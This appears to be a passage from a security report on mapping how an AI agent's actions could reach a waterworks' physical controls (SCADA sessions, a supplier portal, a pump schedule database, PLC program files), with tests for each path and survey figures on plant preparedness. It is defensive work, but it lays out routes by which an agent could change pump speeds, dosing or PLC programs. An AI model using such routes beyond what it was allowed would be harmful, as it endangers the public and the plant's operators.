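| What an agent can change | How the change reaches the plant | What it affects | A safe test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer's screen | Her open SCADA session | Everything she has permission to change | Give the assistant a task on a training copy of SCADA |
| A setting in the pump supplier's web portal | The supplier's cloud connection | The pump's maximum speed | Change it during a planned shutdown and read the value at the pump |
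| The pump schedule in an office database | A SCADA script that runs each night | The second river pump | Add an entry for a dummy pump and see whether SCADA imports it |
| A program file in a shared folder | An engineer who loads the latest version | Everything the PLC controls | Try to load an unsigned file onto a spare PLC |

Each test should use the agent's own account and computer, since an administrator's results may differ. Without spare equipment, engineers can try to write a setpoint's current value back to it while an operator watches. This shows whether the agent has permission to write without changing the dose, though someone should first confirm that the write doesn't trigger anything else. The engineers should check for the command in the network traffic beside the PLC, because a connector may report a failure after the PLC has accepted the change.

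When a test changes nothing, the owner needs to know what blocked it. If *ignition-mcp* blocks a write because a setting on the agent's computer is off, the engineers should turn the setting on and retry, since the agent might be able to do the same. The path is closed only if the SCADA server or the PLC then rejects the write.

Few plants seem to have done this work. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) describes a Takepoint Research survey in which only 11.9% of respondents had made and checked a formal list of the AI decisions that could directly change the physical process, its safety systems or the plant's ability to keep running. Nozomi and another security company sponsored the survey, and both benefit if owners feel unprepared. Similarly, in a smaller companion sample to the SANS survey of 696 practitioners, only 14% of security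 leaders reported routine technical testing of their plants' security.

Who does the mapping also matters. A security analyst can find the firewall rule between the office and the plant, but an operator is more likely to remember that the pump schedule comes from an office database. Leaders in the same sample reported that 83% of their plant security exercises require the office IT security team to take part, but only 58% require plant managers and frontline engineers and operators.

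The map goes out of date whenever someone adds a connector, a supplier releases an update or an engineer writes a new script. The waterworks could repeat the affected tests after each change and the whole set once a year. Cloud services can change without notice, so the test of the pump supplier's portal should run more often than the others.
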